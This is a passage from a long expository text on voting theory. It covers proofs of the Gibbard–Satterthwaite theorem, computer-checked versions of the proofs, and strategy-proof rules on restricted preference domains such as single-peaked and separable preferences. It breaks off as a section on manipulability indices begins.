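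The 36 profiles now reduce to nine pairs of first choices, so the proof for tops-only rules shows that one voter is a dictator. For example, suppose *a* wins when voter 1 names *a* and voter 2 names *b*. Voter 2 then cannot change the winner as long as voter 1 names *a*, so *a* also wins if voter 2 names *c*. Voter 1 can therefore elect either *a* or *c* when voter 2 names *c*. This gives her control of the outcome in that case, so she can elect *b* too. The same reasoning shows that voter 1 gets her first choice at all nine pairs.

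### Step 5: from two voters to any number

Suppose the theorem holds for *n* − 1 voters, and take a strategy-proof onto rule for *n*. If voters 1 and 2 always cast the same ballot, we get a unanimous rule for *n* − 1 voters. This smaller rule is also strategy-proof. If the pair could gain by casting the same false ballot, and they switched to it one at a time, at least one switch would improve the result according to their true ranking. The voter who made that switch could then manipulate the original rule, which we assumed is strategy-proof. So the smaller rule has a dictator.

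First, suppose the dictator is some other voter *j*, whose favourite is *a*. We need to show that *a* also wins when voters 1 and 2 submit different rankings *R₁* and *R₂*. Suppose some *b* won instead. Voter 2 could elect *a* by submitting *R₁*, and would gain by doing so unless *R₂* puts *b* above *a*. If both voters submit *R₂*, *a* wins, but voter 1 could elect *b* by submitting *R₁*. A voter 1 whose true ranking is *R₂* would gain by doing so unless *R₂* puts *a* above *b*. *R₂* cannot put each above the other, so *a* must win, and *j* is a dictator under the original rule too.

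Suppose the dictator is the merged pair. Once we fix everyone else's ballots, voters 1 and 2 face a two-voter rule that is strategy-proof. It is also unanimous, because a voter who missed a shared favourite could get it by copying the other's ballot. By the two-voter case, one of them dictates. If voter 1 dictated for some lists of the others' ballots and voter 2 for others, then some single voter *k* could change the dictator from voter 1 to voter 2 by switching rankings. Her two rankings must order some pair of alternatives differently, say with *a* above *b* in the first. If voter 1 ranks *b* first and voter 2 ranks *a* first, then *b* wins before the switch and *a* wins after it. If *k*'s first ranking is her true one, she prefers *a* and would gain by lying, which strategy-proofness rules out. The same member of the pair must therefore dictate whatever ballots the others cast, which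 completes the proof.

Svensson and Reffgen (2014), in *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited*, also prove the theorem for two voters first, then extend it to more voters by induction. They give three short proofs meant for teaching and a further simplification for neutral rules.

### Tops-only as a consequence

On the universal domain with at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof onto rule ignores voters' second and third choices, although the theorem does not assume this. It follows immediately from the fact that the rule is a dictatorship, but we can also prove it before showing that the rule is a dictatorship, for any number of voters.

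To do this, Bonifacio first shows that the winner is always someone's first choice. Suppose voter 1 could change the winner from *x* to *y* without changing her first choice, *z*. Bonifacio treats all the voters who rank *x* first as one voter and fixes every ballot except theirs and voter 1's. This gives a strategy-proof, unanimous rule for two voters. Such a rule must be tops-only, so voter 1's change cannot have affected the winner.

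For two voters and three alternatives, there are 3³⁶ voting rules that use whole rankings, about 150 quadrillion. Using a computer, Endriss (2023) found that exactly 17 of them are strategy-proof. Three always elect the same alternative and two are dictatorships; all five are tops-only. The other 12 choose between a fixed pair of alternatives and ignore the third. There are four such rules for each of the three pairs: voter 1 decides, voter 2 decides, or one of the two alternatives wins unless both voters prefer the other. Using whole rankings therefore makes it possible to share power over two alternatives, but it adds no strategy-proof rule that can elect all three.

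### Weymark's option-set method

Researchers have proved that strategy-proofness implies the tops-only property in many other settings, usually with arguments specific to each setting. Weymark proposed a common method that uses option sets. Here, we fix the ballots of a group of voters, and the option set contains the outcomes that the remaining voters can still bring about.

Unanimity implies that if the remaining voters agree on the best alternative in their option set, that alternative wins. It also implies that if everyone in the fixed group ranks *x* first, *x* is in the option set, because the others could elect *x* by ranking it first too. The method then has three stages when the domain is universal and the rule is onto.

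1. If everyone in the group ranks *x* first, the option set they leave to the others does not depend on the rest of their rankings. Suppose one member could remove *y* from the set by rearranging her ballot below *x*. Let everyone outside the group rank *y* first and *x* second. Then *y* wins before her change and *x* wins after it, so she would make the change dishonestly to get her favourite.

2. A single voter leaves the others either one alternative or all of them. Suppose her favourite is *x* and she leaves them *x* and *y* but not *z*. If the others all rank *z* first and *y* second, *y* wins. If they all rank *z* first and *x* second, *x* wins. By the first stage, the others leave her the same option set in both cases, since they rank *z* first in both. She could therefore have elected *x* in the first case by lying.

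3. Fixing ballots one at a time extends this to groups of any size. When only one voter remains, she can elect either a single alternative or any alternative she likes. Her first choice then determines the outcome, so the rule is tops-only.

The proof for tops-only rules used the tops-only assumption to show that every option set contains either one alternative or all of them. Here we have shown the same thing without that assumption, and it implies that the rule is tops-only. The remaining steps of the earlier proof then complete a second proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which does not require merging voters.

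The second stage needs voters who rank *z* first and may put either *x* or *y* second. When preferences are more limited, the option sets may take a different form. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Weymark shows that, for these preferences, the option sets are intervals if the possible winners form an interval. The rule must still be tops-only, but it need not be a dictatorship.

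Weymark's method requires every voter to have the same set of possible preferences and a single favourite among the possible winners. It does not cover, for instance, the division of private goods among people who care only about their own share. A rule can also fail to be tops-only when voters have ties at the top. A dictator who likes *x* and *y* equally will accept either, so the rule can use other information to choose between them.

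### Arrow's theorem and the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, concerns methods that turn each profile into a group ranking. The first condition is that if every voter prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking must put *x* above *y*. The second, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how each voter orders those two. With at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, the only methods that meet both conditions copy one fixed voter's ranking.

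We can derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from this by using a strategy-proof onto rule to build a group ranking. We compare *x* and *y* by moving both to the top of every ballot, without changing their order, and checking which one wins. One of them must win because the rule is efficient. The rule is also monotonic, so the result depends only on how the voters order *x* and *y*.

These comparisons cannot form a cycle. If we move *x*, *y* and *z* to the top of every ballot, one of them wins, and by monotonicity it also wins its separate comparison with each of the other two. So the comparisons give a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, and by Arrow's theorem the same voter's ranking always matches it. By monotonicity again, the rule's winner at any profile beats every other alternative in these comparisons. The winner is therefore always that voter's first choice, which makes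 her a dictator.

The construction fails for a manipulable rule such as plurality. Suppose three voters rank *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*. When we move two alternatives at a time to the top, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two votes to one. With all three on the ballot, *a* wins on the tie-breaker even though it loses to *c* alone. The second voter, who prefers *c* to *a*, can therefore name *c* and make it win by two votes to one.

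In 1977 Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved that, with at least three alternatives, every monotonic onto rule is dictatorial. Since strategy-proof rules are monotonic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows immediately, and Endriss teaches it this way. Monotonic rules are also strategy-proof, as *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) explains. Suppose a voter could change the winner from *x* to *y*, which she prefers, by lying. If she moves *y* to the top of her true ranking, *x* must still win, because *y* was already above it. But *y* must also win with this new ballot, because it won with her lie and is now ranked first. Both cannot win, so no such lie can work under a monotonic rule. On the universal domain, the monotonic rules are therefore exactly the strategy-proof ones, and the two theorems cover the same rules.

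Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in their paper on what they call weak pairwise justifiability, derive both Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from this single principle, which applies to rules that choose one winner and to rules that produce rankings.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Written proofs in this field have often skipped cases. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow translated two proofs of Arrow's theorem by the economist John Geanakoplos into a formal language for Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. One of the proofs depends on a lemma that a group must treat every pair of alternatives alike, but the published argument for it omitted a case in which two pairs share one alternative. A textbook version by the computer scientist Noam Nisan also omitted cases. The theorems were correct, and Nipkow filled the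 gaps.

Nipkow then derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, by the construction above. Theorists often call the two theorems equivalent, meaning that each is easy to derive from the other compared with proving it from scratch. Nipkow's derivation was only 20% shorter than the direct proofs of Arrow's theorem, which took 300 to 350 lines, so the label is doubtful if judged by proof length. The current code is in Nipkow (2026), *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, dated 10 April 2026.

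A newer version is part of *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a library of more than 40,000 lines of computational economics in Lean, another proof-checking language. The library includes both theorems, and its proofs add no axioms to Lean's own. The team used AI tools to write and repair much of the code, and found them very effective at routine steps but less reliable at choosing definitions. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of "manipulable", but a person still has to check that the definition matches what economists mean by the word.

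A computer can also search for a counterexample in the smallest case, with two voters and three alternatives. Endriss (2024), in *Automated Reasoning 2*, does this with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of "true" and "false" can satisfy a list of logical conditions. For each of the 36 profiles and each alternative, one variable records whether that alternative wins, giving 108 variables. Of the 1,445 conditions, 1,296 express strategy-proofness. Each of these takes a voter, a profile, another ballot she could cast and two alternatives, and rules out the case where her honest ballot elects the worse alternative and the other ballot elects the better one. The remaining conditions require exactly one winner per profile, make the rule onto and exclude the two dictatorships. The solver finds that no assignment satisfies all the conditions.

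Two further arguments extend this to every larger case. Merging voters turns a counterexample with more voters into one with fewer. To reduce the number of alternatives, we place three of them above all the rest on every ballot. Endriss admits that such arguments can be almost as hard as proving the theorem directly, but considers the small case strong evidence in itself.

The solver's answer does not explain why the theorem is true. Endriss therefore also extracts a smaller set of 199 conditions that cannot all be met, though any 198 of them can. A person could in principle work through these, but the proof above is far easier to follow.

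According to Chatterjee and Sen (2014), the computer scientists Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer search to check the smallest cases of Arrow's theorem and the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. For Arrow's theorem, two voters and three alternatives already allow 6³⁶ possible methods, about 10²⁸, so their program builds up a method gradually and backtracks as soon as the method violates a condition. SAT solving has also produced new results, including a 2026 theorem about rules that output rankings (*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*).

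### Is one bad profile enough to matter?

The theorem might seem trivial, since a single manipulable profile makes a rule manipulable. For example, one rule for two voters and three alternatives elects voter 1's first choice, except that it elects *b* when voter 1 reports *a-b-c* and voter 2 reports *b-a-c*. This rule is onto and technically has no dictator. Only three of its 36 profiles are manipulable. In the exceptional one, voter 1 can get *a* by reporting *a-c-b*, and in the other two, voter 2 can get *b* by reporting *b-a-c*.

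However, manipulable profiles are harder to remove than the objection implies. Step 3 shows that if an efficient rule elects the compromise *c* when two voters rank *a-c-b* and *b-c-a*, at least one of the four profiles in the table is manipulable, whatever the rule does at the other three. A designer who changes the outcome at one of them to prevent one lie will create an opportunity for another. The designer can avoid this only by not electing *c* when the voters report those two rankings.

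A strategy-proof rule guarantees that a voter can safely vote honestly without knowing anything about the other ballots. A single exception removes that guarantee and makes the rule manipulable in the theorem's sense, although the exception may matter little in practice if it almost never arises.

There is also a limit on how rare manipulable profiles can be. For neutral rules with *n* voters and *q* ≥ 4 alternatives, *The geometry of manipulation* (2010) shows that if every profile is equally likely, the chance of a manipulable one is at least 10⁻⁴*ε*²*n*⁻³*q*⁻³⁰, where *ε* is the smallest share of profiles at which the rule differs from a dictatorship. With 100 voters, four alternatives and *ε* = 0.1, this bound is less than one in 10³⁰, far too small to show that manipulation is a practical danger. But there are about 10¹³⁸ profiles, so the bound still implies that more than 10¹⁰⁷ are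 manipulable.

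## When do limits on voters' preferences make honesty safe?

The proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assume that voters could hold any ranking of the alternatives. Economists call the set of allowed rankings a domain. Some smaller domains allow strategy-proof rules that share power among the voters, while others still force a dictatorship.

### Electing the median on a line

Suppose five council members must decide how much to spend on a playground, from 0 to 100 thousand pounds. Each has an ideal amount, called her peak, and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. A member whose peak is 40 must prefer 50 to 60 and 30 to 20. She may prefer either 30 or 60 to the other, because they lie on opposite sides of her peak.

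If the peaks are 10, 20, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40. The member who wants 90 cannot raise it, because any ballot of 40 or more leaves the median at 40. A lower ballot would only reduce it. For every member, the middle two of the other four ballots set the lowest and highest amounts she can elect, which are 20 and 40 for the member who wants 90. An honest ballot elects her peak if it lies in that range and otherwise elects the end of the range nearer to her peak, so she can never do better by lying.

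The mean does not have this property. The mean of the five peaks is 42, so the member who wants 50 can report 90 and raise the mean to 50.

*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with first discussing single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Black's median is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Here, the members at 40, 50 and 90 prefer 40 to anything lower, and those at 10, 20 and 40 prefer it to anything higher.

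On the universal domain, the member whose favourite is 90 might like 20 second best, and she would then name 20 to get it. Single-peakedness excludes this ranking along with most others. The lowest-ranked alternative in a single-peaked ranking must be at one end of the line, the second-lowest at one end of what remains, and so on. This gives two choices at each of *m* − 1 steps, or 2^(*m*−1) rankings. With three alternatives, 4 of the 6 possible rankings are single-peaked, and with ten, 512 of 3,628,800 are.

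### Adding fixed ballots

A council can also add ballots that it fixes in advance and elect the median of all the ballots. A member can't change the fixed ballots, just as she can't change other members' ballots, so the argument for honesty still holds. A median voter scheme for *n* voters uses *n* − 1 fixed ballots. The total, 2*n* − 1, is odd, so there is always a single median.

With five members there are four fixed ballots, and the fifth of the nine ballots wins:

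| Fixed ballots | All nine in order | Outcome | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 90, 100, 100 | 40 | The ordinary median wins. |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 90, 100 | 20 | Spending rises only as far as four members want. |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 90 | 10 | The lowest peak wins. |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10, 20, 30, 30, 30, 30, 40, 50, 90 | 30 | Spending stays at 30 unless all want more or all want less. |
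| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90 | 40 | If everyone names 0 or 100, each vote for 100 adds 20. |

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that the median voter schemes are exactly the rules on the single-peaked domain that are onto, anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof.

The proof is short for two voters and one fixed ballot. Take any rule with these four properties. It is unanimous for the same reason as on the universal domain. Let *α* be the outcome when one voter names 0 and the other names 100. We need to show that the rule always elects the median of *α* and the two voters' peaks.

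Suppose the peaks lie on opposite sides of *α*. Start with the ballots 0 and 100, which produce the outcome *α*, and let the first voter change her ballot from 0 to her peak *p*, which is at most *α*. If this lowered the outcome, a voter whose peak is 0 would gain by naming *p*. If it raised the outcome, a voter whose peak is *p* would gain by naming 0. So the outcome stays at *α*, and by the same reasoning it stays there when the second voter changes her ballot from 100 to her peak.

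Now suppose both peaks are above *α*, at *p* and at a higher amount *q*. The outcome cannot be below *p*, because the voter who wants *q* could then name *p* and get it by unanimity. The outcome also cannot be an amount *β* above *p*. The voter who wants *p* can get *α* by naming 0, and she may prefer *α* to *β*, since they lie on opposite sides of her peak. A tops-only rule uses only the voters' peaks, so its outcome cannot depend on whether she does, and it must choose *p*. The same reasoning covers two peaks below *α*.

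### Giving some voters more power

Without anonymity, the outcome can depend on who wants more spending as well as on how many do. A generalised median voter scheme gives each group of voters a limit, the highest amount that the group can secure when everyone else wants 0. Adding voters to a group never lowers its limit. The outcome is the highest amount *x* for which the group of voters who want at least *x* has a limit of at least *x*. Moulin proved that these schemes are exactly the rules that are onto, tops-only and strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain.

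Suppose a committee has a chair and two ordinary members. The chair alone can secure up to 50, one member alone up to 20, both members together up to 50, and the chair with either member up to 100. If the chair wants 70 and the members want 30 and 10, the outcome is 50. If the chair and the member who wants 10 exchange ballots, the outcome is 30, because both members now want at least 30 and the one who wants more can secure only 20 alone. A dictatorship is the extreme case, in which every group that contains the dictator has a limit of 100 and every other group has a limit of 0.

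*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) connects the two descriptions by showing how to write the median of 2*n* + 1 numbers using only minimums and maximums. A rule that need not be onto may have *n* + 1 fixed ballots, which together with the *n* voters' ballots make 2*n* + 1. If all the fixed ballots are at 30, for instance, the outcome is always 30.

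### What happens when a voter is not single-peaked

Suppose a parent most wants the town to spend 100 on its school. Her second choice is 0, which would let her put the tax savings towards a private school, and her last choice is 50, which would fund a mediocre school. Two other voters name 0 and 50. If she honestly names 100, the median is 50, but if she names 0, the median falls to 0, which she prefers. So she gains by lying, even though the other two voters have single-peaked preferences.

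Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026) prove in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* that the same thing can happen with any ranking that is not single-peaked. Such a ranking has a favourite *t* and places some alternative *a* above another, *b*, even though *b* lies between *t* and *a*. Suppose everyone else names *b*, and the rule elects the named alternative nearest to *a*'s end of the line. An honest vote for *t* elects *b*, but a vote for *a* elects *a*, which this voter prefers. Their theorem also covers alternatives on a tree, such as towns on a road network without loops. If every alternative is some possible voter's favourite, all rules of this kind are strategy-proof only when every ranking in the domain is single-peaked.

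Some median schemes make honesty safe for a wider range of preferences. Take the rule in the table that keeps spending at 30 unless all members want more or all want less. Consider a member whose peak is 50. If she does not get 50 by naming it, the outcome is at least 30 but below 50, and any lie either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Honesty is therefore safe if she prefers amounts closer to 50 within the range from 30 to 50, and prefers 30 to anything lower. She may rank amounts above 50 in any order, for example preferring 100 to 60. Economists call such preferences semi-single-peaked. *On domains that admit well-behaved strategy-proof social choice functions* (Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, 2010) shows that if a domain with enough variety has an anonymous, unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule for an even number of voters, its rankings must be semi-single-peaked.

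Another way to weaken single-peakedness is to arrange the rankings in a sequence, for example from the poorest voter's to the richest's. The domain is single-crossing if each pair of alternatives changes order at most once along the sequence. The rankings *a-b-c*, *a-c-b*, *c-a-b* and *c-b-a* form such a sequence, although two of them put the middle alternative, *b*, last. *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti 2006) shows that median schemes still make honesty safe on these domains, but only if every fixed ballot is at one end of the line or the other. Suppose two voters rank *a-c-b* and *c-b-a*, and the fixed ballot is at *b*. The median is *b*, so the first voter gains by naming *c*, which then wins. If the fixed ballot were at *a*, then *a* would win and neither voter could improve on it.

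A strategy-proof rule can be wasteful when some voters are indifferent between all the alternatives. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026) study this case in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, where the alternatives are amounts from 0 to 1. One strategy-proof rule chooses voter 1's peak or, if voter 1 is indifferent, whichever of 0 and 1 voter 2 prefers. If voter 2 wants 0.5 and everyone else is indifferent, the rule chooses 0 or 1, even though 0.5 would be better for her and no worse for the others. The rule is also not tops-only, because the outcome depends on how she ranks 0 and 1, not just on her peak.

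An indifferent voter can also lie to help a friend without hurting herself. De and colleagues therefore require that no pair of voters can lie so that one gains and the other does not lose. With three or more voters, the only onto rules left each have a fixed target. Such a rule elects the target if it lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise elects the peak nearest to it. If every voter is indifferent, the rule elects a default amount.

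### Choosing a set of objects

Suppose a town can build a stadium, a car park, both or neither. A resident's preferences are separable if she regards each project as good or bad whatever else the town builds. Adding a good project to any set then makes the set better for her, and adding a bad one makes it worse.

Three residents vote on each project separately, and a project needs two votes:

| Resident | Favourite outcome | Vote on stadium | Vote on car park |
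|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | yes | yes |
| 2 | stadium only | yes | no |
| 3 | neither | no | no |
| Result | | built | not built |

If resident 3's preferences are separable, she has no reason to lie. Voting for the car park would get it built as well as the stadium, and she dislikes the car park whatever else is built.

But suppose she most fears a stadium without a car park, because visitors would then park in her street. She ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as neither, car park only, both, stadium only. This ranking is not separable, because she wants the car park only if the stadium is built. Her favourite outcome has no car park, yet she now gains by voting for one, since this changes the outcome from stadium only to both.

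Voting by quota generalises the example by giving each object its own required number of votes. Voting by committees is more general still, and specifies the winning groups for each object, which are the groups of voters whose support is enough to choose it. The stadium might need the mayor's vote and one other, while any two votes suffice for the car park. A winning group must still win if more voters join it. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, proved that the voting-by-committees rules are exactly the onto and strategy-proof rules when voters may have any separable preferences. They did not need to assume that the rule is tops-only, although voting by committees always is, because a voter's favourite set determines all her votes.

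These rules can be inefficient. Suppose three districts each want a bridge. Each values its own at 3 and loses 1 for every bridge built elsewhere. Under majority voting, each bridge gets only its own district's vote, so the town builds none. Yet all three districts would prefer building all three bridges, which would give each a net gain of 1. On the universal domain, every strategy-proof onto rule is efficient. With three or more objects and separable preferences, however, only the dictatorial rules in this family are efficient.

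### A few rankings can force a dictatorship

A domain can be tiny and still force a dictatorship, so a large reduction in the domain does not always make honesty possible, as it does with single-peaked and separable preferences. Two alternatives are linked if one ranking in the domain has them first and second and another has them second and first. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (2003) prove in *Dictatorial domains* that every strategy-proof onto rule on a domain is dictatorial if the alternatives can be listed so that the first two are linked and each later one is linked to at least two before it.

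With *m* alternatives, this takes only 2*m* − 3 links, and two rankings are enough for each link. For ten alternatives, 34 well-chosen rankings therefore force a dictatorship, while all 512 single-peaked rankings allow the median, so the result depends on which rankings remain rather than how many.

In the stadium example, eight rankings of the four outcomes are separable. Any outcome can come first, the two that differ from it by one project come next in either order, and its opposite comes last. Swapping the last two places in all eight rankings moves the opposite to third and produces Resident 3's troublesome ranking, among others. The first and second choices stay the same, but the new set of rankings is what economists call a circular domain, and every unanimous strategy-proof rule on it is dictatorial.

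*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2026) gives another sufficient condition. Repeated swaps of two neighbouring alternatives must connect any two rankings in the domain without leaving it. From any ranking, such swaps must also be able to lead to at least two different new first choices, with the original first choice staying on top until the last swap.

The proof for two voters by Panda and colleagues shows why each alternative needs two neighbours, meaning alternatives that can replace it as first choice through a single swap. Say that a voter secures *x* if *x* wins whenever she names it. The proof first shows that if *x* and *y* are neighbours, either voter 1 secures *x* or voter 2 secures *y*. Now suppose *x* has neighbours *y* and *z*, and voter 1 does not secure *x*. Then voter 2 must secure both *y* and *z*. Voter 1 cannot secure *y*, because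 if she named *y* and voter 2 named *z*, both would have to win. The first result, with *x* and *y* exchanged, then implies that voter 2 secures *x*. So each alternative is secured by some voter. The same voter must secure them all, because otherwise two alternatives could again have to win at once.

The single-peaked domain does not meet this condition, because a voter whose peak is at one end of the line has only one possible neighbouring peak. Adding single-dipped preferences removes this exception. A single-dipped voter has a worst point and prefers alternatives further from it, as a resident might judge sites for a prison along a road. Some of these voters rank one end of the road first and the other second, which makes the two ends neighbours and turns the line into a ring. If each voter may be either single-peaked or single-dipped, the only unanimous strategy-proof rules are dictatorships.

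Panda and colleagues also ask what happens if voters can tell only small lies, swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their true ranking. Any domain on which unanimity and resistance to small lies force a dictatorship must satisfy their condition. The converse holds if every rule that meets these two requirements is tops-only, but whether it always holds is unknown. The size of the lie can matter a great deal, as it does on the circular domain, where no two of the eight rankings differ by a single swap. A voter limited to small lies therefore cannot lie at all, so every rule on that domain resists small lies.

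A domain can also exclude whole profiles instead of particular rankings. The proofs in the previous section relied on profiles in which everyone prefers one alternative to another. Such unanimity may be rare when there are many voters. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, exclude every profile where all voters agree on the order of some pair. They find that, with at least three voters, every strategy-proof rule with three or more possible winners is still dictatorial.

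Putting some of the excluded profiles back can allow a rule that is neither dictatorial nor manipulable. Suppose the number of voters is odd, the alternatives are *x*, *y* and *z*, and we restore the profiles at which everyone ranks *z* first. The rule elects *z* at those profiles and holds a majority vote between *x* and *y* at all others. A single voter can change the winner to *z* only if all the others already rank it first. She must then rank *z* last, since otherwise everyone would prefer *z* to *x* or to *y* and the profile would not be in the domain, so she does not want to elect *z*.

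### How little is enough to escape

With three alternatives, excluding one ranking is enough to make honesty safe, as the earlier rule for the domain without *c-a-b* showed. That rule is anonymous, meaning it treats all voters alike, but it doesn't share power sensibly. It elects *a* whenever anyone names it, so a single voter can impose *a* on a million others.

Even with this rule, whether honesty is safe depends on which alternative the rule favours. Berga and colleagues compare it with a rule that elects *b* if everyone names *b*. Otherwise, that rule elects *c* if everyone prefers *c* to *a*, and *a* if not. Suppose one voter ranks *c-b-a* and the rest rank *b-a-c*. The second rule elects *a*, although everyone prefers *b* to *a*, and the voter who ranks *c* first can get *b* elected by naming it instead. The original rule elects *b* without anyone lying, because someone names *b* and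 nobody names *a*.

A simpler rule works whenever everyone who ranks some alternative *x* first ranks the same alternative *y* second. One voter dictates unless she names *x*; then another voter chooses between *x* and *y*. If *x* is the first voter's favourite, naming it gets her either her first or second choice, and naming something else could not get her *x*. Chatterji and Zeng (2022) call this rule almost dictatorial in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*. When *c-a-b* is the only missing ranking, everyone who ranks *c* first ranks *b* second, so the rule applies. The same is true of any smaller domain for three alternatives in which each alternative can be a voter's favourite, so among such domains only the universal one forces a dictatorship.

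With four alternatives, excluding up to three of the 24 rankings is not enough. Each pair of first and second choices appears in two rankings, and both must be removed to break a link, so removing three rankings breaks at most one of the six links. The other five still meet the condition of Aswal and colleagues. Removing four rankings can be enough. For example, the almost dictatorial rule becomes strategy-proof if we exclude the four rankings that have *d* first but do not have *c* second.

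### When a strategy-proof rule can use second choices

A strategy-proof onto rule with at least three alternatives uses only first choices on the universal domain, and also on the single-peaked domain when the possible winners form an interval. Weymark's proof for the single-peaked case again uses the option set that a voter leaves to the others. Suppose a voter whose peak is *x* could remove *y* from this set by rearranging her ranking below *x*. The remaining set still contains *x*, so let *z* be its member closest to *y* on *x*'s side. If everyone else has *y* as their peak and likes *z* best among the remaining options, *y* wins before the change and *z* wins after it. Since *z* is either her peak or between her peak and *y*, she prefers *z* to *y* and gains by misreporting her ranking, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

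*Tops-Only Domains* (Chatterji and Sen, 2011) gives general conditions on a domain of preferences under which every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only. Such a rule depends only on voters' first choices. The paper also shows how to build these domains from connected networks of alternatives. The conditions concern how varied the domain's rankings are, because the proofs need voters who could gain by misreporting if the rule used anything below their first choices.

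The domain without *c-a-b* does not have enough variety. Berga and colleagues describe an anonymous, strategy-proof rule on it that elects the first efficient alternative in the order *b*, *c*, *a*. If one voter ranks *a-b-c* and the other *c-b-a*, the rule elects *b* as a compromise. If the first voter instead ranks *a-c-b*, both prefer *c* to *b*, and the rule elects *c*. The first choices are the same in both cases, so the rule is not tops-only.

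Chatterji and Zeng use these distinctions to classify a broad family of domains. Each domain must contain two exactly opposite rankings and enough others to connect all the alternatives by single swaps, and must meet a technical condition on alternatives with only one neighbour. Within this family, a domain permits a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule if and only if, for some alternative, all voters who rank it first share the same second choice. In each such domain, either the rankings are semi-single-peaked and an anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule exists, or every tops-only strategy-proof rule lets one voter dictate over some central group of alternatives.

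Their example of the second kind is a railway that runs from one suburb to another through a city centre. Stations 3, 4 and 5 are in the centre, which also has a metro, so people living there may rank those three in any order. Suburban residents prefer stations closer to home and, of the three central stations, like the nearest best. One possible rule gives voter 1 her favourite whenever it is in the centre. If she prefers station 1 or 2, the rule picks the station closest to 3 on the stretch of line between the lowest and highest first choices. For example, if she names 1 and the others name 2 and 6, station 3 wins. If she names 1 and all the others name 2, station 2 wins. The voters share power over the suburban stations, but only voter 1 chooses among the central ones.

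Most of the rules that spread power widely therefore need preferences that are close to single-peaked. Chatterji and Zeng give an exact condition for domains in their family where every strategy-proof rule is tops-only. Such a domain has an anonymous strategy-proof rule if and only if it is single-peaked on a line. Outside the family, other structures can work, such as separable preferences. Economists still lack a complete description of the domains that force a dictatorship.

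### Are real preferences single-peaked?

Single-peakedness is plausible when voters choose an amount of one thing, such as a tax rate, and less so when they choose between candidates who differ in several ways. The French presidential election of 2002, discussed earlier, gives some indirect evidence about candidates. From left to right, the order is Jospin, Chirac, Le Pen, and preferences are single-peaked on this ordering if nobody ranks Chirac last.

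Le Pen's share of the vote rose by less than one percentage point between the first round and the runoff. It is therefore reasonable to infer that almost none of Jospin's supporters preferred Le Pen to Chirac, although vote totals do not show how individuals changed their votes between the rounds.

The runoff result also tests only half of the condition, because Le Pen's supporters could vote for him again without revealing whether they preferred Chirac or Jospin as their second choice. A voter who ranked Le Pen first, Jospin second and Chirac last would also violate single-peakedness. Under the median rule, such a voter could gain by naming Jospin if the other voters were evenly split between Jospin and Chirac. The median rule is guaranteed to be strategy-proof only if no voter has a ranking like this, so finding that almost nobody does is not enough to establish the guarantee. How much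 a few exceptions matter depends on how often one of them could change the result.

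## How often can a vote be manipulated, and is the manipulation hard to find?

A rule counts as manipulable even if only one voter could gain by lying, at only one profile. To compare rules, we can count the profiles at which somebody could gain by lying and divide by the total number of profiles. Bednay, Tasnádi and Yadav (2021), in *On the manipulability of a class of social choice functions*, call this share the Nitzan–Kelly index, after two researchers who proposed it in the 1980s.

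If each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others, then every profile is equally likely, and the share is also the probability that somebody could gain by lying. Theorists call this model impartial culture. It is unrealistic, because most electorates favour some alternatives over others, but it makes rules easy to compare.

### Counting manipulable profiles by hand

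We have already counted 36 manipulable profiles out of 216 (16.7%) for plurality with three voters, three alternatives and ties going to *a*. In each of these profiles, the three voters have different first choices, so *a* wins the tie, and at least one of the two voters who did not rank *a* first ranks it last.

The status-quo rule keeps *a* unless all three voters name the same alternative. A voter can change the outcome only if the other two name the same alternative other than *a*, say *b*. She gains by joining them only if she prefers *b* to *a* but does not rank *b* first, so her ranking must be *c-b-a*. There are 3 choices for this voter, 2 for the alternative the others name, and 2 × 2 for the rest of their rankings, which gives 24 of the 216 profiles, or 11.1%.

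The comparison depends on what we treat as equally likely. A model called anonymous impartial culture ignores which voter has which ranking and treats every combination of rankings as equally likely. With three voters and three alternatives, there are 56 combinations, and 6 of them are manipulable under each rule, so the two rules tie at 10.7%. The status-quo rule loses its advantage because some of its manipulable combinations contain the same ranking twice. Such a combination can be assigned to the voters in only three ways, compared with six if all the rankings differ, so it has less weight under impartial culture.

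### The least manipulable rule based on first choices

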